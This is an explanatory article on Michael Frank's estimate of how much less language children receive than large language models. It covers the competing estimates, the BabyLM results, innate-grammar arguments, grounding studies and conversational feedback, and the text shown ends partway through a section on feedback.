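# Michael Frank's "Bridging the data gap between children and large language models": the estimate, the explanations and the responses

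## How Frank counted the words, and how other estimates compare

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) is a three-page article by Michael C. Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford University. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting text, and its developers train it on far more words than any person hears or reads. Frank calls this difference the data gap. He estimated its size and asked how people manage with so much less.

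Frank runs Stanford's Language and Cognition lab. In a summer 2023 episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 171 Mike Frank*, the host introduced him as a researcher who focuses on how children learn their first words. *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published his article that November as a Forum piece, a short format in which an author can raise a question without reviewing a whole field. The article contains one graph, some arithmetic and about a paragraph on each possible explanation, but no experiment.

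The ability that interests Frank most is in-context learning, or doing a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt (the text a user types in) with no further training. OpenAI's researchers tested it on their model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), typically putting 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt. According to Frank, this ability seems to emerge only in models with very large amounts of training data. Yet children reason flexibly about new tasks from an early age, and by middle childhood they quickly master new games and devices. In machine-learning terms, children have better sample efficiency, meaning they need less data to reach a given level of performance.

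### Frank's arithmetic

Frank takes a million words a month as a "soft upper bound" on the speech that people produce around a child. At that rate, the total is 60 million words by age five and 240 million by age 20, which he rounds to 200 million. Reading two or three books a week, at 100,000 words a book, adds another 10 to 16 million words a year, and Frank assumes that a 20-year-old has been reading for 10 to 15 years. He settles on a total of 400 million words for a literate 20-year-old and acknowledges that a constant reader would exceed that.

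Frank bases his lower bound on 100,000 words a month, an estimate for children who grow up with limited language around them, and leaves out reading. That gives 6 million words by age 5 and 24 million by age 20. Frank prints 30 million for age 20, but the difference doesn't affect anything that follows.

On the other side of the division stand the models. Developers count training text in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, so a text has more tokens than words. Frank credits GPT-3 with 500 billion tokens and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, with a trillion. He states the results in orders of magnitude. One order is a factor of ten, so three orders are a factor of a thousand and five are a factor of 100,000. He does not print the individual ratios, but they follow from his figures:

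| Person | Words so far | GPT-3 (500 billion) | Chinchilla (1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year-old, little speech | 6 million | 83,000 times | 167,000 times |
| 5-year-old, much speech | 60 million | 8,300 times | 16,700 times |
| 20-year-old, little speech, no reading | 30 million | 16,700 times | 33,300 times |
| 20-year-old, much speech and reading | 400 million | 1,250 times | 2,500 times |

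Frank's "three" corresponds to the well-read adult in the bottom row of the table, and his "five" to the five-year-old in the top row. In the abstract he writes that models receive "four or five" orders of magnitude more language than children, while the caption of his graph has "three to five". The ranges differ because the abstract is about children, whereas the graph runs to age 20 and so includes readers. The two five-year-olds in the table come out at roughly four and five orders.

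Most of the spread comes from the people Frank considers, whose word counts differ by a factor of nearly seventy, compared with a factor of two for his two models. The right person to compare with a model depends on what one wants to explain. For the question of how much language is enough, the child who hears little speech is the better choice, because that child also learns to talk and, as Frank points out, can pick up the rules of a new board game at school.

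### What the recordings show

Frank took his upper figure partly from Emmanuel Dupoux's *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence* (2018), so Dupoux's numbers are not an independent check on it, but they do show the detail behind the rounded figure. Dupoux, a cognitive scientist in Paris, wants to build systems that learn language from the input infants actually get, so he needed to know how much they get. In a supplement, he put the results of four earlier studies on a common scale.

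The studies are small and not much alike. Hart and Risley sent an observer into American homes for an hour a month, and Dupoux uses data from their 13 families of highest socio-economic status and 6 of lowest. Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow used the same schedule with six English-speaking families in an American city and six families in a rural Mayan community. Weisleder and Fernald made daylong recordings of 29 Spanish-speaking families of low socio-economic status in the United States. Van de Weijer recorded one Dutch child.

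Some of these researchers counted words, some utterances and some hours. To convert between them, Dupoux assumes that a child is awake for 9 hours a day and that a word lasts 400 milliseconds, which makes 9,000 words in an hour of continuous speech. Where a study gives only utterances, he multiplies by an average length of 4.43 words for high-status families and 3.47 for low-status ones. He tells readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt". In millions of words a year, they are:

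| Group | All speech: mean | All speech: range across families | Child-directed speech: mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban US, high status (Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow) | 18.2 | 11.2 to 25.7 | 11.0 |
| Urban US, high status (Hart and Risley) | 11.0 | 5.2 to 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Dutch child (van de Weijer) | 9.3 | one child | 1.4 |
| Rural Maya (Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow) | 4.5 | 3.3 to 5.8 | 2.1 |
| US Spanish-speaking, low status (Weisleder and Fernald) | 3.3 | 0.46 to 9.4 | 2.0 |
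| Urban US, low status (Hart and Risley) | 3.3 | 1.2 to 5.0 | 2.0 |

Frank's monthly bounds come to 12 million and 1.2 million words a year. The upper bound is close to the average for Hart and Risley's high-status families and well below the average for Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow's. Plenty of ordinary households exceed it, so "soft" is a fair description. The lower bound is below every group average and level with the quietest family in Hart and Risley's sample, though at least one Spanish-speaking family fell far below it. Using the most and least talkative families in the table instead would raise the upper bound by a factor of 2.1 and reduce the lower bound by a factor of 2.6. Those changes are small compared with a data gap of several thousandfold. The First 1,000 Days recordings, which provide a measured check, gave 6 to 27 million words per child.

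Dupoux points out that the amount of speech children hear varies by more than a factor of ten, but the timing of their milestones hardly varies with it. Babies start babbling in recognisable syllables between 6 and 10 months. If the timing varied as widely as the input, he notes, some would start at 6 months and others at 5 years. He infers that fairly little language is enough to trigger the early steps, which is a good reason to take Frank's lower bound seriously when comparing children with language models.

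Child-directed speech is speech addressed to the child, and total speech also includes what the child overhears. In four of the table's six groups, total speech is about 1.6 times child-directed speech. These ratios are similar partly because Dupoux treats Hart and Risley's counts as child-directed speech only, and scales them up to totals with proportions (64% and 62%) from two of the other studies. The ratio is higher in the other two groups, at 2.2 for the Mayan families and 6.7 for the Dutch child. The Dutch child heard 931 hours of speech in a year, of which only 140 were addressed to the child.

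Frank's upper bound explicitly includes all the language around the child. If overheard speech teaches a child little, the gap would be between 1.6 and 7 times larger. That adjustment is bigger than any due to uncertainty about the length of a word or of a baby's day, but it is still less than one order of magnitude.

### Why another count came to a thousand

Warstadt and Bowman arrived at a smaller ratio a year before Frank, in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (2022). They wanted to use language models to test claims about what children could learn without inborn knowledge of grammar. The size of the models' advantage mattered to them because a model's success in learning a rule is weak evidence about children if the model received far more language than any child gets.

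Their range for children is 2 to 11 million words a year. The upper figure comes from Hart and Risley and the lower from a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues. They assume that the rate stays the same throughout childhood and take the beginning of puberty as a rough end point for learning a language. By then a child has heard between tens of millions and 100 million words. For the models they list 1 billion words for ELMo (2018), 3.3 billion for BERT (2018), 30 billion for RoBERTa (2019) and 200 billion for GPT-3 (2020), and they equate these amounts with 300 to 20,000 years of human experience. At 10 million words a year, GPT-3's total does come to 20,000 years, but the figure of 300 years fits BERT better than ELMo, whose total would come to 100 years.

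Warstadt and Bowman write that the most effective models of the day had "roughly one thousand times" the language available to a typical child. If a child gets 100 million words, RoBERTa was trained on 300 times as many and GPT-3 on 2,000 times as many, and a thousand is a round number between them.

By Frank's figures, GPT-3 was trained on 8,300 times as much language as a five-year-old who hears a lot of speech has heard. That ratio is about four times Warstadt and Bowman's for the same model. Age explains part of the difference, since they use 100 million words by puberty, 1.7 times Frank's 60 million at age 5. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from different figures for GPT-3's training data, which are 500 billion tokens in Frank's article and 200 billion words in Warstadt and Bowman's.

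Both numbers are based on *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. OpenAI assembled five collections of text totaling 499 billion tokens, which is Frank's figure: a filtered crawl of the web, a set of linked web pages, two sets of books and English Wikipedia. But OpenAI stopped training at 300 billion tokens and drew more heavily on the sources it thought better, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times and less than half of the web crawl.

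*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that the tokenizer GPT-3 also uses turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens a word. At that rate, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens come to about 212 billion words.

Warstadt and Bowman have the better figure for the amount of language used to train GPT-3. Frank's figure is the size of the dataset from which its training text was drawn, and he plots it in tokens on an axis labelled in words. The 2.4-fold error hardly matters for most purposes, because his estimate spans orders of magnitude, but it does matter at the bottom of his range. On the corrected count, GPT-3 received about 530 times as much language as the literate 20-year-old, which is less than the three orders of magnitude (1,000 times) that Frank gives as a minimum. Chinchilla still exceeds that minimum, at about 1,800 times if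 its tokens convert to words at the same rate.

Researchers also disagree about what Hart and Risley counted. Warstadt and Bowman treat 3 to 11 million words a year as all the speech in the home. Dupoux gets nearly the same totals by treating the original counts as child-directed speech and scaling them up. The match may be a coincidence. Dupoux's child-directed figure for the high-status families works out to about 2,150 words an hour over a 9-hour day, and a 14-hour day at the same rate would give 11 million words a year without any overheard speech. Several of the best-known estimates are based on the homes Hart and Risley studied, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

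### The gap for newer models

Training sets have grown since 2023, while the figures for human language input have stayed the same. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Stronger models have since appeared, but Llama's total is public, while many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, as Frank had already complained. Dividing Llama's total by Frank's human figures gives 39,000 times the language of the literate 20-year-old, 260,000 times that of the five-year-old who hears much speech and 2.6 million times that of the five-year-old who hears little. The gap is now 4.6 to 6.4 orders of magnitude. Counting words instead of tokens would lower both ends of that range by about 0.15, if the rate of 1.4 tokens a word holds for a different tokenizer and for text in many languages.

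Frank has changed his wording to match. In the abstract of a June 2025 talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, he wrote of "at least three to four" orders of magnitude and "sometimes as much as six". *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) compares 10 to 100 million words in early childhood with 1 to 10 trillion for modern models, a gap of four to six orders of magnitude. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) assumes 30,000 words a day and treats a token as a word, which makes the 9 trillion tokens used to train a small Llama model equal to 821,250 years of human experience.

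This growth is a reason to be careful with the ratio. Between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 the gap widened about thirtyfold by Frank's way of counting, though children had not become better at learning. The ratio measures how much text developers chose to use, but sample efficiency, which Frank wants to explain, depends on how much they needed. A model trained on a trillion tokens might have learned to do some of the same things with much less text. Frank remarks that the field has given little priority to finding out, because adding data worked so well.

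Frank's claim about small models connects the ratio to efficiency. In 2023 he wrote that language models with human-like amounts of training data produce at best incoherent "autocomplete", with no in-context learning. He was blunter in an August 2026 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, reported in Wilkins (2026), *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*. Toddlers, he said, begin to produce sentences after 10 to 30 million words, whereas with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and 30 million words "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". His figures describe toddlers from talkative homes. A child who hears a million words a month reaches 30 million at two and a half. At the average for Dupoux's low-status groups, this takes nine years, but those children speak in sentences before then, so Frank's comparison, if anything, understates children's advantage on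 this point.

But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and it would take experiments to find out what a better design could do with 30 million words. Frank's article offers three explanations for the gap, which may all be true. Evolution may have prepared the human mind before it meets any data, children connect words with what they see, hear and touch, and they get much of their language in conversations that adults simplify for them. Frank also cautions that part of the apparent gap may come from testing children on easier tasks, and with more help, than models get. Whether words are the right thing to count is a separate question.

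## Explanations that lie in the learner: innate knowledge and better learning

Frank's first explanation is that children start out with more than a language model does. He draws on the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, who hold that infants have core knowledge, a small set of inborn expectations about objects, agents and events. An infant with these expectations takes a dog to be a single thing that holds together, moves by itself and still exists when it goes behind the sofa. The infant then only has to learn that people call it "dog". A language model starts from random numbers and learns only from text. Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues make the weaker claim that the mind's architecture constrains learning so that core knowledge emerges quickly, even if it is not inborn.

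Either version would help a child most with learning what words mean. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky make a stronger claim about grammar.

### The gap as an argument for innate grammar

In 2023 Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute Chomsky's approach because they learn grammar with a relatively unconstrained architecture. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) replied in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that the data gap supports Chomsky. Children hear comparatively little language, and most three-year-olds have vocabularies of under a thousand words, yet their sentences largely obey the grammar of the language around them. Any finite set of sentences is compatible with many grammars, including some that no human language has. A child who considered all of them would need far more evidence to find the right one. Kodner and colleagues conclude that children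 consider only a restricted set of grammars, and that this restriction is innate. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

Kodner and colleagues support their claim with computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can work out from given data. No procedure can learn every computable language from arbitrary examples with a feasible amount of data and time. Piantadosi had cited a proof by Chater and Vitányi that an ideal learner can acquire any computable language from examples alone. Kodner and colleagues point out that the proof covers only examples generated by a computable process, and that it assumes a learner that can do calculations no computer could.

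The mathematics shows that a learner needs some inductive bias, a preference for some generalisations over others before it has seen the data, but not that this bias has to be about grammar. Kodner and colleagues themselves cite an experiment on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The transformers apparently inferred a hierarchical rule from a small dataset that fitted a linear rule equally well. Kodner and colleagues also suggest that any bias that let a model learn from little data would be a form of Universal Grammar, Chomsky's name for the innate part of our knowledge of language. That definition is so broad that almost any successful learner would count as evidence for their view.

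Dupoux gives a rough limit on how much can be innate. He puts the part of the genome that separates humans from apes at 5% of 3.2 billion bases, or 160 million. Each base is one of four letters and takes two bits, so the total is 40 megabytes. A neural network that recognises the speech sounds of a single language took about 400 megabytes when he wrote. Infants therefore can't be born with finished systems for all 6,000 or more languages and just pick one.

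Dupoux calls that an extreme case, and his argument is weak against milder ones. Spelke and Kinzler think other animals share our core knowledge. If so, the limit would be the whole genome, which is 800 megabytes by the same arithmetic, though those genes also have to build the rest of the body. Innate grammar could be small too. In some of the models Dupoux reviews, the child only has to set a few yes-or-no switches, and one sentence may be enough to set a switch.

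### Taking advantages away from a model

Warstadt and Bowman propose testing such claims by taking an advantage away from a model and seeing whether it still learns. Their example is the sentence "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", which has clauses embedded three deep. Someone might claim that learners must encounter sentences of this depth before they can tell that "lives" is right there and "live" is wrong. To test this, a researcher can delete every such sentence from the training text, train a model on the rest and check whether it detects the error.

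If the model succeeds, children probably don't need those sentences either, provided the model has no other advantage over children, such as a built-in preference for hierarchical grammar. The model's lack of grounding (the link between words and what a learner sees, hears, touches or does) doesn't weaken the conclusion, because grounding could only make the task easier for children.

A failure is harder to interpret, because the deleted sentences may have been essential or the model may have needed the grounding that children have. To rule out the second possibility, the researcher would have to give the model every advantage a child has, which is much harder than removing text. These experiments are therefore better at refuting claims that children need innate grammar than at supporting them. Warstadt and Bowman acknowledge that even if a model succeeds, the knowledge it learned may still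 be innate in children, since a child born with it has a head start.

### Grammar from 100 million words

The models' most obvious advantage over children is the amount of text they train on. BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, removes most of that advantage by limiting the training text to 100 million words in its Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small. In the first competition, entrants could train on the same text as many times as they liked.

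In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) report on the first competition, which they organised. They supplied a collection of English text. About 56% of it was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% came from sources meant or suitable for children. They received 31 papers and 162 models. Their main grammar test was BLiMP, in which a model must assign a higher probability to the acceptable sentence in each pair, so guessing would score 50%. For GLUE and SuperGLUE, they trained the models a little further on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A third test, MSGS, measures whether a model generalises from grammatical features (a score of 1) or from surface ones such as sentence length (−1).

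| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE and SuperGLUE | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, best baseline | 10 million words | 63% | 62% | 0.10 |
| ELC-BERT, Strict-Small winner | 10 million words | 80% | 74% | 0.29 |
| OPT-125M, best baseline | 100 million words | 75% | 70% | 0.13 |
| ELC-BERT, Strict winner | 100 million words | 85% | 78% | 0.47 |
| BootBERT, Strict runner-up | 100 million words | 86% | 79% | 0.28 |
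| RoBERTa | 30 billion words | 87% | 79% | 0.24 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | web-scale | 84% | 84% | 0.26 |

RoBERTa's training set was 300 times the size of BootBERT's and bought it one point on BLiMP. The best entries were a few points short of people. For the grammar that BLiMP covers, then, most of the text in a large training set is surplus, and a gap measured in words supplied greatly overstates what a model needs. (Llama 2's GLUE score isn't strictly comparable, because Wilcox and colleagues gave it examples in the prompt instead of training it further.)

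These results also bear on the debate over the poverty of the stimulus. Wilcox and colleagues selected the parts of BLiMP that linguists have used in that debate, such as the rules for turning a statement into a question and the limits on which phrases a question can ask about. On average, the entries did about as well on these as on the rest. Before the first competition, Kodner and colleagues had objected that tests built from sentence pairs can contain accidental clues, which neural networks are notorious for exploiting. The positive MSGS scores are a partial answer, though 0.47 is far from consistent reliance on grammar. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) studied constructions, which pair a form with a meaning, and found that models from the 2024 competition had learned a diverse range.

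The reasons for the winners' success are less clear. ELC-BERT builds on an earlier design, LTG-BERT, that keeps a word's content separate from its position in the sentence. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that this could make abstract roles such as "subject" easier to learn. ELC-BERT also feeds each layer a weighted mix of all the layers before it. But its makers went over the 100 million words more than 450 times, for a total of over 45 billion words, and over the 10 million words more than 2,000 times. Much of the winner's lead came from this repetition. When Wilcox and colleagues retrained both designs with only 20 passes, the scores fell to the level of the other leading entries, and ELC-BERT did no better than LTG-BERT. The most popular strategy, sorting the text from simple to difficult, hardly helped.

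Later competitions suggest that design matters as well. Charpentier (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, reports that more computation did not always improve performance, so computation alone does not explain some methods' gains. The 2025 winners included a diffusion model, which learns by restoring corrupted text, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. For 2026, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, kept the two word limits and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. This track was needed because children learn whichever language surrounds them.

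None of this resolves Frank's original complaint, which was about models that can't stay coherent or take on a new task, because a model can pick the correct sentence from a pair and still be unable to write one.

### A thousand days of one child's speech

BabyLM's entrants start with written words, which an infant has to discover in a stream of sound. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) started from the sound. Their First 1,000 Days project recorded 15 American families for 12 to 14 hours a day. They have analysed eight of the children so far, with 1,900 to 6,600 hours of usable audio each. They trained a separate neural network on the speech around each child, day by day in chronological order.

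The network starts with no phonemes, words or word boundaries. One part sorts 20-millisecond slices of sound into 512 categories that it forms itself. Another part learns to predict which category comes next. Raviv and colleagues count a word as learned once the network has confidently predicted its sequence of sounds 15 times. By that standard, the networks with enough recordings learned thousands of words. Across the eight children, the networks developed sound categories matching 36 to 38 of the 39 English phonemes. Their vocabulary growth was on average within 22 days of the child's own, as measured by a standard checklist on which parents mark the words their child knows.

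An innate inventory of speech sounds therefore looks unnecessary, at least for clean speech. The speech was very clean because Raviv and colleagues transcribed the recordings and had a text-to-speech program read the transcripts in eight women's voices, which removed the noise, the overlapping talkers and the natural melody of speech. And the parents were reporting which words their children understood, but knowing what a dog is takes more than predicting the sounds of "dog".

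The close match in timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Raviv and colleagues used each child's vocabulary curve to adjust three settings for that child, including the amount of replay.

Replay is the most interesting part of the model for the data gap. At the end of each simulated day, the network goes back over speech from earlier days, favoring recent ones. For the child called Coral, who heard about 10 million words a year, a single pass taught the network very little. It needed 25 to 30 exposures a day, or at least 250 million words of processing a year. Wilcox and colleagues likewise found that most of the benefit of repetition came within 20 passes. If children's brains do something similar, a count of the words they hear understates how much they get out of them. There is good evidence that brains reactivate recent experience during sleep, but the model only assumes that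 an infant goes over a day's speech two dozen times.

Even with replay, the network needed a lot of speech. Trained on 30% of Coral's daily speech, about 3 million words a year, it learned only 80 of the 649 checklist words by 24 months. Children in the low-status American families in Dupoux's table hear close to that much speech on average, and at age two they generally understand many more than 80 words. The network therefore matches a child who hears a lot of speech, but is still less efficient than children who hear little.

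### Children whose learning speeds up

Frank's own latest proposal is that children become better learners as they go. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), Frank starts from a common picture of vocabulary growth. Each word is a bucket, every time the child hears the word a drop falls in, and the child learns the word when the bucket is full. He asks whether the drops stay the same size. In his model, the chance that a child says a given word depends on age in months, *t*:

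log-odds = ξ + κ × log(*t* / 18) + log(365) − δ

Here δ is the difficulty of the word, ξ is the child's learning efficiency at 18 months, and 365 is the number of waking hours in a month. Recordings from four other projects show that adults speak to children at a roughly steady rate as the children grow, so age stands in for the amount of speech heard. The important term is the exponent κ (kappa). If kappa is 1, the drops stay the same size, and twice the experience doubles the odds that the child says the word. If it is above 1, later drops are bigger.

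Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying a particular word at 18 months. By 24 months the child has heard a third more speech, which raises the chance to 13% if kappa is 1 and to 78% if kappa is 12.

Frank fitted the model to parents' checklists for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, in three American datasets, one Norwegian and one Japanese. The estimates of kappa were between 10.6 and 13.3. A version with kappa fixed at 1 fitted far worse, and predicted that children would learn some of the checklist words at 254 months, or 21 years.

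He then trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words from CHILDES, the main public archive of transcribed conversations with children. A three-year-old has heard roughly that many words. For each word, he measured how steeply the model's surprisal (how poorly it predicted the word) fell as the training text grew, which gives a kappa on the same scale. Kappa was about 1, both within a single training run and across 180 models trained on between half a million words and the full set. Each doubling of the text removed about a fifth of the remaining avoidable error, however much text the model had already been trained on, whereas children's proportional gains grew with experience.

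The methods for estimating kappa differed between children and models, so Frank also applied the models' method to the children's data. In two of the American samples, this gave typical kappas of 8 and 10, still far above 1. The exact figure depends on the assumption that experience counts from birth. If nothing a child heard before 8 months counted, the growth in the example above would need a kappa of about 7.

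One difference remains after this check, which is that a parent either ticks a word or leaves it blank, while a model's surprisal falls gradually. A child's knowledge of a word may also grow gradually, with the child saying the word only once that knowledge passes some threshold. The ticks would then appear abruptly even if the knowledge grew at a steady rate. In Frank's equation, a sharp threshold and an accelerating learner produce the same steep curve, so part of the contrast between children and models may come from what he measured.

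Another of Frank's results doesn't depend on the steepness of the curve. He estimated how often children had heard each English word by the age at which half of them said it, and the number was much lower for words learned at later ages. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, he writes, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. The checklists may exaggerate the fall, because they list words that toddlers commonly learn and so leave out rare words that take many hearings. Still, this result is more direct evidence than the steepness of the curve that children need fewer hearings to learn a word as they get older.

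Frank offers two explanations for the acceleration, which can both be true. One is maturation. As children's memory improves and they process speech faster, they get more from each sentence. The other is learning to learn, where children use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. A child who knows "cup" and hears an unfamiliar word while looking at a cup and a whisk can guess that the word means the whisk.

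The two readings have different consequences for models, because ordinary training has no counterpart to a maturing brain, but a model might learn to learn. In-context learning is the closest thing so far, and it usually appears only after training on far more text than children get. Frank notes that training a model specifically to pick up words from a few examples may be another route. He also cites a result against the simplest form of learning to learn, in which each known word makes later words easier. Mitchell and McMurray added this effect to a bucket model and found that it could not create acceleration that the spread of word difficulties didn't already produce.

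Frank acknowledges that parents' reports reflect how well a child speaks as well as which words the child knows, so a toddler whose pronunciation improves may seem to be learning words faster. He also acknowledges that the case for acceleration rests on how well the model fits, since he changed nothing in any child's experience, and that his comparison covers only GPT-2 and none of the BabyLM winners. He thinks simple changes in the amount or order of speech probably can't explain the acceleration, but that richer input or richer exchanges with caregivers might contribute.

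## Explanations that lie in the experience: senses, conversation and active learning

A child who hears the word "dog" can often see a dog. Frank thinks this sensory grounding helps children build and revise theories of how the world works and learn which things a word applies to. A language model has to infer both from text.

Few people would dispute that seeing dogs helps a child understand "dog", but grounding can explain the data gap only if it also reduces the number of words a child needs to hear.

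### A child's input in bytes

One response to the gap is that children don't get less data than language models, because most of their data isn't language. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, makes the best-known version of this argument. The blog post *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about a megabyte a second, which gives 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes. LeCun rounds this to 10¹⁴ and gives the same figure for the training text of a large language model. The 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1, at roughly four bytes each, come to 6.2 × 10¹³ bytes, which is close to the child's total.

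An earlier version of the argument, summarised in *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), favored the child much more. It assumed that each optic nerve has a million fibres carrying ten bytes a second each, so the two nerves together carry 20 megabytes a second. This would give the child 50 times as much data as the biggest models. LeCun's newer figure for the eye is a twentieth of that rate, or 1 megabyte (8 megabits) a second. It is more plausible because estimates for the optic nerve range from about 1 to 10 megabits a second.

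Even an accurate byte count would be a poor measure of how much children can learn from what they see. Each moment of vision is nearly the same as the one before, and an hour of looking at the ceiling adds as many bytes as an hour at the zoo. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but argues that a system needs redundancy to learn without labels. That may be true of learning how objects move, but for learning words, it matters more how often children can see what people are talking about.

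### Learning words from head-camera video

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) describes that model and extends the work to more children. One network turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the words spoken at that moment. Training makes the two lists more alike when they come from the same moment and less alike when they don't. When given a word and four pictures, the model chose the right picture 61.6% of the time on 22 common categories, where guessing would score 25%.

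Vong and Lake used about 500 hours of video from three children, who wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They trained separate models for each child and tested them on 41 categories, using frames from videos left out of training. The best scores were 51%, 43% and 49%. Ordinary networks can therefore learn some common nouns from what a child sees and hears, without built-in knowledge of objects or words.

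The models' knowledge was narrow, however. On photographs of objects against a white background, the models for the first child scored 36% to 37%, and those for the other two averaged 30% and 28%. More data from the same home hardly helped. With 3.5 times as much training data as the original model, the first child's model reached only 63.2% on the 22-category test. Ambiguity in some of the test pictures may be part of the reason, since CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of captioned web images, scored only 66.7%.

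Vong and Lake also used a version of CLIP to measure how well each utterance matched the picture. Only 4% to 8% of the pairs matched well. The child with the lowest-scoring model had parents who often talked about things that weren't in view.

*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a project that includes Frank and Dupoux, examined how much this mismatch matters. The team trained two kinds of model on four collections of roughly equal size. The contrastive model learns to match pictures with words, as Vong's does, and the generative model learns to write captions. The models were then tested on matching words and sentences to pictures, where guessing would score 50%. The alignment score in the table measures, from 0 to 1, how clearly real pairs of pictures and words differ from randomly shuffled ones.

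| Training material | Alignment | Contrastive model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant head-camera video (863 hours) | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adult head-camera video | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The models learned almost nothing from the infants' video. This test was harder than Vong and Lake's because it included rare words, adjectives and grammar as well as common nouns. When Lin and colleagues shuffled three-quarters of the captions on the photographs, the contrastive model still scored 61.2%, so it can learn despite many mismatched pairs as long as the rest are good. Infants' video seems to contain too few good pairs even for this model.

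Children learn from this kind of experience anyway. Lin and colleagues suggest that children follow a speaker's gaze and pointing, connect words with things that happened a moment ago, and notice the effects of their own actions. The models had none of these abilities, so their failure doesn't show that grounding is useless to children.

### Whether sight reduces the need for words

Lin and colleagues also tested whether training with pictures made a model better at language alone. With the infants' video, scores on language tests fell from 72.4% to 71.4% for the contrastive model's text network and from 58.8% to 54.6% for the generative model. Even with the captioned photographs, the largest gain was 0.2 points, which is smaller than the variation between training runs.

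BabyLM's multimodal track, in which half of the 100 million words came with images, has been no more encouraging. Charpentier reports that the only entry in 2025 averaged 49.0 on the language tasks. The organisers' own two models with images averaged 54.7 and 55.8, about the same as a GPT-2 trained on text alone (55.4). The track is a poor test of grounding because it had so few entries and because image captions replaced half the ordinary text. One workshop paper did report beating the organisers' models, and its authors argued that the required image data was holding models back. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the organisers had merged the track into the text-only ones.

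A direct test would train models with and without images on increasing amounts of text, and measure how much less text the models with images need. Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues came close to this in 2024. They found that images helped models learn word meanings, but almost only when the models had very little text.

*The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, by Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, compares vocabulary checklists filled in by the parents of 40 children, blind from birth and with no other diagnosis, with checklists for 6,574 sighted children. The blind children were on average 7.2 months behind in the number of words they said, although 19% were ahead of the typical sighted child. The blind and sighted children's vocabularies contained much the same kinds of words.

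The blind children's average age was 24 months, so a typical one had the vocabulary of a sighted child of about 17 months. If both hear speech at the same rate, the blind child needed about 1.4 times as much speech to learn the same number of words. This figure is rough because the children varied widely and the delay grew with age. But the data gap is a factor of thousands, and having no sight at all seems to increase the amount of speech a child needs by far less than a factor of ten.

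That result is hard to reconcile with the argument from bytes, since all of LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes come through the eyes. Other kinds of grounding could still matter, because blind children touch, hear, smell and taste. Speech also teaches children about things they can't perceive. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025), blind and deaf children say or sign some words for such things before age two, though less often than words for things they can perceive.

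### Conversation and feedback

Frank also credits the simplified conversations children take part in. He contrasts them with a model's training text, which comes from unrelated sources and does not change in response to what the model does. He cites reinforcement learning from human feedback as support. In this method, people rate or compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. He thinks this "interaction training" is probably what made ChatGPT good at conversation.

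Developers train models with feedback after the models have already learned from hundreds of billions of words. This shows that a little feedback can change how a model uses what it knows. To show that feedback reduces the amount of language a model needs, someone would have to give it to a model that had seen no more language than a child.

BabyLM's interaction track, introduced in 2025, did roughly that. A small model could learn from a larger one, as long as it received no more than 100 million words in total and generated no more than 100 million. In the organisers' own system, the small model continued a passage and Llama 3.1 corrected the continuation for grammar, coherence and relevance. The small model then trained on the corrected version and learned to prefer it to the original. In the winning entry, the small model finished stories and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability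 and creativity.

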